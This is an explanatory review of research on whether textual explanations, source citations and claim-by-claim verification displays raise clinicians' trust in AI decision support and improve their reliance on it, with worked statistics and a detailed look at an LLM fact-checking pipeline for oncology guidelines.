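# Explanation and verification as ways to build clinicians' trust in AI decision support

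## Explanations, citations and verification, and how trust in them is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, such as an alert for two drugs that interact. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) that has learned patterns from data, and it is often hard to trace how they reach a recommendation. The clinician still has to decide whether to act on it. To help, developers have tried having the software give reasons in words, cite sources, or show the evidence for each claim so the clinician can check it. Experiments on these features test whether they raise clinicians' trust and, separately, whether they help clinicians tell right advice from wrong.

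### One recommendation shown three ways

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man has high-risk prostate cancer that has not spread, with a Gleason score of 9 (a grade, up to 10, for how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope). The software recommends radiotherapy with six months of hormone therapy. Radiotherapy is right, but six months of hormone therapy is too short. That length is usual for intermediate-risk disease, while the standard for high-risk disease is closer to two or three years.

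In the first version, a paragraph of reasons follows the recommendation: radiotherapy alone would leave too great a chance of relapse, hormone therapy lowers the testosterone that the cancer needs to grow, and six months balances this benefit against bone loss and fatigue. This is a textual explanation, meaning reasons for an AI recommendation written in ordinary language, usually by the same model. It reads sensibly, and a clinician who does not already know the right duration will find nothing to object to.

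The second version replaces the paragraph with a reference, "National Prostate Guideline, section 6.3". This is a source citation, which points to a guideline, paper or record meant to support a statement. The clinician can now discover the mistake, but only by reading section 6.3.

The third version is a verification interface, a display that sets each claim beside the evidence needed to check it:

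| Claim | Evidence beside it |
| --- | --- |
| The cancer is high-risk. | Pathology report: Gleason score 9. |
| Radiotherapy with hormone therapy is a standard treatment. | Guideline: "Offer radiotherapy with hormone therapy in high-risk disease." |
| Hormone therapy should last six months. | Guideline: "In high-risk disease, continue hormone therapy for two to three years." |

The conflict in the last row takes a few seconds to see. Each row holds roughly one atomic fact, the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, give the example "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

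These formats overlap. A paragraph of reasons can quote the guideline, and a citation that opens at the highlighted sentence is nearly a verification interface. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, treat ease of checking as a spectrum and argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow checking. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, point out that "explainability" has no agreed definition, and researchers also apply it to saliency maps, which are coloured overlays marking the image regions that most influenced an AI prediction. Two studies of "explanations" may therefore have tested quite different things.

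The text in such systems usually comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. An LLM can state something false or unsupported by its sources, which is called a hallucination, and it does so as fluently as it writes everything else. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) partly remedies this. The developer cuts chosen documents into short passages and stores a numerical representation of each. The software then fetches the passages closest in meaning to the question, and the LLM answers from them. Mistakes are still possible; in the invented case, the software might have fetched the passage on intermediate-risk disease.

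Vladika and colleagues added a fact-checking step to RAG. Their software splits an answer into atomic facts, retrieves new guideline passages for each one, has the LLM judge whether the fact is true, and rewrites those judged false. The automatic check caught 50% of hallucinations in the question set used to tune the system, 38% in a separate test set and 25% in real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists agree on treatment). Only 1 to 2% of facts were hallucinations, so these percentages are based on a handful of statements. The right passage for a fact came first 75% of the time and was among the top three 92% of the time. A clinician using such a display therefore still has to read the passages, and will sometimes find the wrong one beside a claim.

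### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a clinician's stated willingness to depend on an AI recommendation, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is how often, or how far, a clinician's decisions follow the AI. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI means explainable AI, links trust to questionnaires and reliance to observed behaviour, and warns against substituting one measure for the other. For a choice such as a diagnosis, researchers count how often clinicians agree with the AI or switch to its answer. For a quantity, they can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their initial figure towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap. A doctor who plans a dose of 40 mg, sees a recommendation of 60 mg and settles on 55 mg has moved 15 of the 20 mg, a weight of 0.75.

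A physician may accept a system's predictions while having little or no trust in it, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes as "reliance without trust". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI correlated with how often they followed it at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who drew on the AI's explanations tended to report higher reliance, and those who drew on the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance. These correlations don't establish cause, but a low rating may sometimes come from a person who is checking carefully.

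Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overruling it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found two that measured agreement with incorrect advice, under the names "overreliance" and "automation bias". The distinction matters because automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. A clinician can also scrutinize wrong advice carefully and be persuaded by it.

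A hypothetical experiment shows why the distinctions matter. Clinicians judge two comparable sets of 100 cases, one with only the AI's recommendations and the other with textual explanations as well. Each case has two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80 cases in each set. The clinicians' average trust rating is 3.1 out of 5 without explanations and 3.8 with them. Each table cell gives the count without explanations first, then the count with them.

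| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrules the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (80 cases) | 64 → 66 (appropriate reliance) | 16 → 14 (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 6 → 14 (over-reliance) | 14 → 6 (appropriate reliance) |

With the explanations, clinicians follow the AI in 80 cases, up from 70, but correct decisions fall from 78 (64 + 14) to 72 (66 + 6). The explanations would have looked successful in a study that measured only trust or only agreement.

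Overall reliance, or how often people follow an AI's recommendations, is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Their accuracy would be 100% if, in every three cases, they followed both correct recommendations and overruled the wrong one, but 33.3% if they followed the wrong one and overruled one of the correct ones.

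Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the explanations had made clinicians ten percentage points more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They would have followed 8 more correct recommendations and 2 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 6 correct decisions, without getting any better at telling the two apart. Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Determining whether a feature helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice requires looking at the two rows of the table separately.

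Agreement with an AI also does not always show reliance, because the clinician may have reached the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation when the human's own recommendation was different. Measuring this requires asking people for an answer before they see the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 did so. Researchers can then calculate how often people switched answers when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answers when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

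### Reading an effect size

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often report differences in trust as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average):

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If the average rating is 3.5 among clinicians who see explanations and 3.0 among those who don't, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, then d = 0.5.

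A more intuitive form is the chance that a random person from the higher group scores above a random person from the lower one. If scores in both groups follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the gap between two such people is also normal. Its average is d standard deviations, and its own spread is √2 times as wide as that of a single score, because two people's variation goes into it. The chance that the gap is above zero is then

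Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. With d = 0 the chance is 50%, a coin toss. It is 56% for d = 0.2, 64% for d = 0.5 and 71% for d = 0.8. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, use height for comparison: in a sample of 19-year-olds, d between men and women was about 0.86, so a random man was taller than a random woman a little over 70% of the time. In the Munich oncology trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), linking each claim to a guideline raised trust with d = 0.94, or about 75%, against 0.25 to 0.50, or 57 to 64%, for more traditional forms of transparency.

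These conversions are approximate for trust ratings, which come in whole steps and often cluster at one end of the scale. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) found in simulations that the conversion from d could be substantially biased when data were skewed or the groups differed in spread, while d itself was little affected.

Studies also differ in which standard deviation they use. When the same clinicians rate both versions, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the changes in rating, which is smaller when each person's two ratings are closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, a d of 0.5 becomes 0.79 on the same data. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, complains that quantities calculated in such different ways are all called Cohen's d.

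By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these labels as a fallback for researchers with no earlier findings to compare against. According to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, he regarded them as relative to the field and even to the research method. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* reports lower benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, drawn from published results in social psychology. The labels also don't measure importance. Lakens gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with d = 0.1. A large d for trust would be undesirable if the advice were often wrong.

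### What vignette studies can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from vignette studies, experiments in which participants judge written or simulated patient cases. The researchers know the right answer to every case, can show everyone identical cases, and can randomly assign who sees which version of the software, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the version. They can also plant errors, which would be unethical with real patients. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the AI suggestions for one group. Vignette studies are therefore a good way to test whether a feature can change judgement, and in which direction.

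It is a poor way to measure how much the feature would change care, because participants cannot examine the patient or wait for another test result. They also know someone is studying their answers, and their mistakes harm nobody.

The researchers also choose how often the AI errs, and this choice can determine whether explanations improve or worsen decisions. In the invented experiment above, explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 80% to 82.5% and the rate of following wrong advice from 30% to 70%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, decisions got worse. With one that is right 98% of the time, the same rates would make decisions 1.65 percentage points more accurate, even though clinicians would still follow more than twice as many of the wrong recommendations. At these rates, explanations improve decisions only if the AI is right more than about 94% of the time.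 This calculation assumes that clinicians would stay as alert when errors were rare, which a short experiment with many errors cannot establish.

Trust also changes with experience. Kelly and colleagues distinguish trust based on a model's reasoning from trust based on its record of performance. A participant who sees a few cases in one sitting has little record to judge. Of the 45 clinician studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and only three used LLMs. Two took place in real clinical settings, one followed decisions over time, and none examined what happens when clinicians get feedback on their own performance.

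## What clinicians say they want and what studies of explanations have found

In interviews, clinicians regularly say they want AI recommendations to come with explanations. But when researchers compare the same software with and without explanations, trust is often about the same. The mismatch comes partly from what clinicians want the explanations for and partly from how researchers ask about trust.

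### What clinicians want explanations for

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype alert system. The prototype warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning. Two methods of identifying these factors gave different lists for the same patient. In one case, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other.

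This didn't bother the clinicians much, as long as the warning itself was right. Six of the 14 said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then work out what was happening with the patient. Twelve said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking, and eleven said trust comes from repeated use and from seeing predictions turn out to be right. They thought explanations were most useful for junior staff, for complicated patients and while a tool is new. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

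The researchers deliberately chose only cases in which the warning was correct, so the interviews can't show whether these clinicians would have used a poor explanation to spot a false alarm, which is where an explanation could help most.

Staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina described more specific uses for explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 of them, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, a mock-up that displayed each patient's risk of viral failure (treatment no longer controlling the virus) and the factors behind it. One participant would open the explanation only if the AI's estimate differed from their own. Another didn't need a risk score, because the patient's viral load already gave that information, but wanted to know how much of the risk came from homelessness or drug use. If housing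 was a large factor, a social worker could try to find the patient somewhere to live.

The same staff gave the statement "This system is trustworthy" an average of 3.88 out of 5, against 4.69 for "It is easy to learn to use it". The researchers told them that the risk levels on the screen were illustrations and did not come from a working model. The staff had no predictions to judge, so their trust rating is a first impression of the design.

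When clinicians rank what would make them trust an AI, they tend to put explanations below evidence that it works. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Participants put clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust, although they consistently asked for explanations too. Health professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* likewise treated accuracy and reliability as the main preconditions for trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as highly important before seeing any, and about as important afterwards. These findings are compatible, because a clinician can want an explanation to question a surprising recommendation or decide what to do next without expecting it to increase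 their trust in the system.

### Charts, tables and text

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German professionals which form of explanation they preferred. The group consisted of twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. All of them looked at the same patient in a prototype that estimates, from seven blood measurements, the risk that heart failure is about to get suddenly worse. They saw three explanations of one prediction:

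- A bar chart from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. A long bar for a blood marker means that it moved the estimated risk a lot.
- A table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the patient's measurements that would have changed the prediction.
- A short rule in words, naming two measurements and the thresholds that put the patient in the high-risk band.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the chart first, and ten ranked the textual rule last. "In everyday practice, visualization beats text", one cardiologist said. The internist complained that the rule restated what any specialist knew. The table took longer to read, and six people at first mistook its three scenarios for measurements on successive dates. One cardiologist noticed that it included a sodium level no patient could survive, and worried that a colleague might order a transfusion just because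 the table linked higher haemoglobin to lower risk.

The interviewers asked how far each explanation helped clinicians recognize when to trust the predictions and when to be wary. Eleven people commented positively on the chart and four negatively, compared with twelve and three for the table and seven and six for the textual rule. The table therefore did at least as well as the chart, the overall favourite, on the question closest to appropriate reliance. But these are opinions about a single case, and nobody had to pick out a wrong prediction.

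The rankings also don't show that clinicians dislike text itself, because the rule contained much less information than the chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes experiments that varied content and format separately, with members of the public and medical students. The experiments compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that removes one input at a time and records how the prediction changes. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 in text over SHAP in a chart, which suggests that people were mostly responding to the text. Medical students may simply differ from cardiologists who have read lab results for decades.

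Clinicians' preferences are an uncertain guide to which explanations are useful. In the chest X-ray experiment *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinicians did not prefer the explanation that helped them most.

### Asking about trust and measuring it

Many studies ask clinicians directly whether explanations increase their trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists such questions, including "Does the explanation provided add toward your trust of model predictions?" To answer, clinicians have to guess how much they would have trusted the same predictions without the explanation, and those who approve of explanations in general are likely to say yes.

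*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a typical result. Twelve cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP output. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust" in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The study had no comparison group of cardiologists who saw only the predictions.

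In a controlled comparison, clinicians rate the system with and without the explanation on a statement that does not mention explanations, such as "I trust this system", so they do not have to guess how the explanation affects their trust. Results from these comparisons vary more than clinicians' opinions about explanations.

### Two reviews of the evidence

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles from a March 2023 search of two databases and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Jackson and colleagues, whose review extends to May 2025, found 19 studies of explainable AI. Ten measured attitudes such as trust, and 13 measured performance, usually diagnostic accuracy.

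| Outcome | Studies | Rose | Fell | No clear effect | Depended on the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attitudes such as trust (Jackson and colleagues) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Performance with the AI (Jackson and colleagues) | 13 | 5 | 2 | 6 | – |

The five increases in the first row are weaker evidence than they look. One study had ten participants, and another did not report how many it had. A third surveyed 31 pathology professionals, about 70% of whom agreed that explanations had increased their trust, so it too recorded opinions about a change. The findings of no effect also vary in quality. One came from two physicians, and another came from 13 radiologists and used their confidence in their answers as a proxy for trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher in all ten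 studies. Only one entry in their table mentions explanations in natural language, so the review provides little evidence about text written by an LLM.

The largest study to find no effect on trust had a much better design. Gaube and colleagues gave 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays and diagnostic advice, with or without annotations on the image to explain the advice. The annotations had little or no effect on trust. They made the non-radiologists somewhat more accurate, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Explanations can apparently help clinicians without increasing their trust in the system.

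Naiseh and colleagues conducted both studies with variable results, working with physicians and pharmacists in cancer care. In the first, they interviewed 16 clinicians about five types of explanation. Some skipped the explanations because reading them delayed the decision, or because they seemed redundant or too complex. Others misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. The second study, with 41 participants, compared four types of explanation and no explanation for recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants found counterfactuals and examples of similar cases easier to understand than the other types. They accepted recommendations more readily when given an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

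In two of the three studies where trust fell (second row of the table), it fell when the AI explained incorrect advice, so the explanation may have exposed the error. But three studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong, because the explanations led them to accept bad advice. One of these three also found that explanations increased acceptance of correct advice, so it showed both effects, as in the invented experiment in the previous section. According to the review's abstract, explainable AI "increased clinicians' trust", but only four of the ten studies found an increase.

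Some of the variation comes from the type of explanation. Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of the particular case led to better performance than general descriptions of the model in one study, and to more agreement with the AI in another. They also found one study in which clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing figures on its performance, as the interviews would suggest.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes clinical experiments in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, but did not necessarily make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people who saw the same explanations.

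### Confidence without trust in the Oxford ultrasound study

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same clinicians, which few studies do. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps and parts of similar images from the model's training data to show, for example, that the current image resembled one of a 30-week fetus.

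The model's estimate alone cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation changed much less:

| Measure | Estimate only | Estimate and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.10 |
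| Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% |

To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers counted the model as right whenever its estimate was more accurate than the clinician's own. Of the six changes, only the rise in confidence, of just 0.06 points, was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that explanations leave trust unchanged, because the study was much better able to detect changes in confidence. Participants rated their confidence on every image, giving 650 ratings per stage, whereas each trust statement had ten answers per stage. With ten people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect on trust in either direction. A large increase in trust is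 unlikely, since answers to both trust questions shifted toward less trust.

Individual responses to the explanations also varied widely, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit. The researchers suspect that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match how they judge fetal age by eye. This fits what the Australian intensive care staff said about tools that agree with their own thinking.

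Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate with them, with a correlation of 0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the reduction in error. This is encouraging but based on only ten people. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of prescribing, by Nagendran and colleagues, that found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

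More detailed explanations did not consistently raise clinicians' trust or accuracy in a breast cancer experiment either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians diagnosed five sets of ten breast images. They had no AI for the first set and only the AI's diagnosis for the second. The later sets added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the tumour, then how confident the AI was about the location. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, as they did in Oxford, so practice or tiredness may have hidden an effect of the explanations or produced a change that looked like one.

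### Results in favour of explanations

The strongest support from a large clinical sample comes from Liu and colleagues' survey of 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, one of the five positive studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Physicians who considered AI results more explainable were also more inclined to trust and use AI. The sample is large enough to make the association credible, but the survey measured only physicians' opinions. Physicians may rate AI as both understandable and trustworthy simply because they like it, in which case adding explanations would not increase their trust much.

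Higher ratings of explainability do not always come with higher ratings of trustworthiness. In the vignette study *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged one of three scenarios involving AI. Average explainability ratings were 3.92 for a triage system and 4.47 and 4.54 for the other two, a fairly large difference, but trustworthiness ratings were about the same for all three. The scenarios differed in more than explainability, and the sample was large enough to detect only large effects. The result is therefore only a reason for caution about inferring one rating from the other.

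Better evidence that text can raise trust comes from outside medicine. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 users rated charts of how an AI had reached its predictions, with and without LLM-written explanations of the charts. The text raised trust by an average of 0.255 points, or 0.387 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes follow a normal distribution, about 65% of users (Φ(0.387)) would trust the AI more with the text and 35% would trust it less.

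The text raised users' trust by 0.255 points, a real but modest effect, and almost all of that rise went along with users feeling that they understood more. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points, and trust rose by 0.682 points for each extra point of rated understanding. Multiplying the two gives about 0.239 points, nearly the whole rise in trust. Among users who felt they understood no better than before, the expected change in trust was close to zero.

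The researchers measured understanding but did not manipulate it, so this pattern cannot prove that understanding caused the trust. If it did, that would explain some of the clinical results. A cardiologist who reads a rule they have known for thirty years gains no understanding from it and has no new reason to trust the model. The ratings also record only whether people felt they understood. A clear explanation of a wrong prediction could produce the same feeling and the same increase in trust.

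## The Munich oncology trial, where each claim was linked to a guideline

Clinicians' trust rose much further in a trial where they could check an AI's advice claim by claim. *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust...* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, May 2026) reports this randomized trial. The researchers presented an LLM's cancer treatment recommendations as separate claims, each linked to its source in a guideline. The 356 clinicians gave 21 trust ratings each, 7,476 in all. The claim-by-claim format raised trust from 26.9% to 66.5%, an effect of d = 0.94. More traditional transparency methods had effects of 0.25 to 0.50.

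### How big the effect is

The percentages and the d indicate changes of about the same size. If ratings are normally distributed with a constant spread, and those above a fixed cutoff count as trusting, then the average rating is about 0.6 standard deviations below the cutoff when 26.9% of ratings are above it, and about 0.4 above the cutoff when 66.5% are. That is a shift of about one standard deviation, close to the reported 0.94.

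The same method gives a rough idea of what the traditional features would have achieved from the same starting point:

| Effect on trust | Chance that a random clinician with the feature reports more trust than one without it | Ratings that count as trusting, starting from 26.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d = 0.25 | 57% | 36% |
| d = 0.50 | 64% | 45% |
| d = 0.94 | 75% | 63% |

If all these effects share a baseline and a standard deviation, claim-by-claim links raised trust by 0.44 to 0.69 standard deviations more than the traditional features did, a clear advantage but smaller than the headline d. A randomly chosen clinician with the links would then report more trust than one with a traditional feature 62 to 69% of the time.

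An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7,476 ratings carry less information than ratings from 7,476 separate people would, because a clinician who trusts one recommendation tends to trust the next. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports this pattern among nurses and physicians who also gave 21 ratings each. But even with only two groups of 50 clinicians, each giving one rating, the 95% confidence interval around a d of 0.94 would run from about 0.5 to 1.35.

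The reason for the clinicians' higher trust is less clear. Some may have followed the links and found that the guideline agreed with the advice. Others may have been reassured just by seeing a guideline attached to every claim. Both groups would give higher ratings, but only those who followed the links would notice a guideline that disagreed. The value of the higher trust therefore depends partly on how often the claims are wrong and how often the linked evidence would reveal it.

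The same group's fact-checking software provides some evidence on this. Vladika and colleagues, whose team includes Adams, describe the trial's format as "a practical application of the fact-checking algorithm". This description covers splitting recommendations into claims and linking them to guidelines, but it is unclear from it whether the software also corrected errors before the clinicians saw the recommendations. The error rates below are therefore for the software and may not apply to the advice in the trial.

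### How the software checks a claim

The software works from guidelines on prostate and breast cancer, which it divides into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 350 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does all the writing and judging, and its instructions for most steps include four examples prepared by an expert.

In the invented prostate cancer case from earlier, the patient has high-risk disease, and the correct length of hormone therapy is two to three years.

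1. **Answer the question.** The software fetches the seven passages closest in meaning to the question, and the LLM writes an answer from them. Suppose one passage is about intermediate-risk disease, and the LLM wrongly recommends six months of hormone therapy.
2. **Split the answer into atomic facts.** The median answer gives seven. One of them is "In high-risk prostate cancer, hormone therapy with radiotherapy should last six months."
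3. **Check each fact.** The software searches the library again, this time for the seven passages closest to that one fact. They include the passage recommending two to three years in high-risk disease, so the LLM labels the fact false.
4. **Rewrite false facts.** The LLM changes "six months" to "two to three years", and the software checks the new version in the same way. It repeats the cycle until every fact passes, up to a maximum of three times.
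5. **Rebuild the answer.** The LLM rewrites the full answer with the corrected fact in it.

When Vladika and colleagues skipped the new search in step 3 and had the LLM check facts against the passages it had used to write the answer, it caught fewer errors and raised more false alarms. In the example, those passages include the one that caused the mistake.

The software also treats the doctor's question as evidence. No guideline includes this particular patient's Gleason score of 9, so the LLM might otherwise label that fact false. But the software doesn't verify the patient's details, so if the doctor types the wrong Gleason score, the check will confirm it.

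A small error in step 2 can also make the check fail. Suppose the LLM shortens the fact to "Hormone therapy should last six months." This leaves out which patients the fact applies to, so the search may return the passage on intermediate-risk disease, where six months is correct. The LLM would then label the fact true, and a display could show a genuine guideline sentence beside a recommendation that is wrong for this patient. Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that errors can carry over from one step to the next, since an LLM performs every step.

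In the separate task of finding the best passage to show beside each fact, the software ranked the right passage first 75% of the time and among the top three 92% of the time. If these successes were independent, the right passage would rank first for all seven facts in a typical answer only 13% of the time. Showing three passages per fact would include the right one for all seven facts 55% of the time, but the clinician would have three times as much to read.

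### How often the checker is wrong

Vladika and colleagues had medically trained people judge the software's labels on four sets of questions:

| Question set | Questions | Atomic facts | False facts caught | "False" labels that were correct | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 50 | 428 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 404 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
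| Real tumour board cases | 40 | 519 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 474 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers refined their instructions to the LLM on that set. On the other three sets, the software caught about half of the false facts. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions, where GPT-4o caught 50%.

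The researchers deliberately prompted the LLM checker to err towards labelling facts false. With no examples in its instructions, it caught 44% of false facts, and 95% of its "false" labels were correct. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its "false" labels were correct (66% in the final version). The researchers accepted more false alarms because a correct fact labelled false can still be correct after the LLM rewrites it. This was usually the case, but in the tumour board cases, 17% of the correct facts labelled false became wrong when the LLM rewrote them.

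For a clinician reading the result, the most dangerous mistake is a false fact that the software has approved. In the tuning set, the LLM labelled 91 of every 100 facts true, and 2 of those 91 were wrong, a rate of 2.2%. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer with seven approved facts contains at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − 2/91)⁷ ≈ 14%

The 2 is rounded, so the estimate could be anywhere from 11% to 18%. Errors probably also cluster in difficult questions, in which case fewer answers would contain a wrongly approved fact, but some would contain several.

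The software seems to approve false facts much more often for real patients. It labelled at least one fact false in 32 of the 40 tumour board cases, so it issued at least 32 such labels. About 85% of these, or 27, were correct. Since the software detected only 46% of false facts, there must have been about 59 in total, and it approved about 32 of them. That is roughly 0.8 wrongly approved facts per case, compared with 0.15 for a seven-fact answer at the tuning set's rate. The tumour board answers were longer, averaging 13 facts, but this explains only part of the difference.

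Fact-checking also improved the tumour board answers most, with half getting better. Vladika and colleagues point out that the answers to the other questions were almost directly in the guidelines, which left less to correct. Hard cases therefore produced more errors for the software to fix or miss.

Published figures for these cases differ. The preprint by Vladika and colleagues gives the checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on true and false facts) as 78% in the text and 91% in a table. The journal version, published in September 2026, gives 72% in both places.

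Checking every fact uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone, which makes the software slower and more expensive. A simpler method, Self-Refine, has the LLM criticize and revise its own answer, and it can correct more. On a benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 28.3, while fact-checking raised it to 26.5. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking raised the score by 4.4 points and Self-Refine by 0.8. Even when it corrects more, Self-Refine doesn't link each claim to a passage that the clinician can check.

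Results also depend on the LLM. On the tuning questions, MedGemma 27B caught 83% of false facts, while Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, caught 46%. Most other medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may well catch more errors. But even when a claim is true and the passage beside it is genuine, the passage may not be enough to confirm the claim.

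### Quotations that support only part of a claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 LLMs and 222 invented clinical questions. The answers were in four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each LLM had to write a short answer and follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation from the guidelines.

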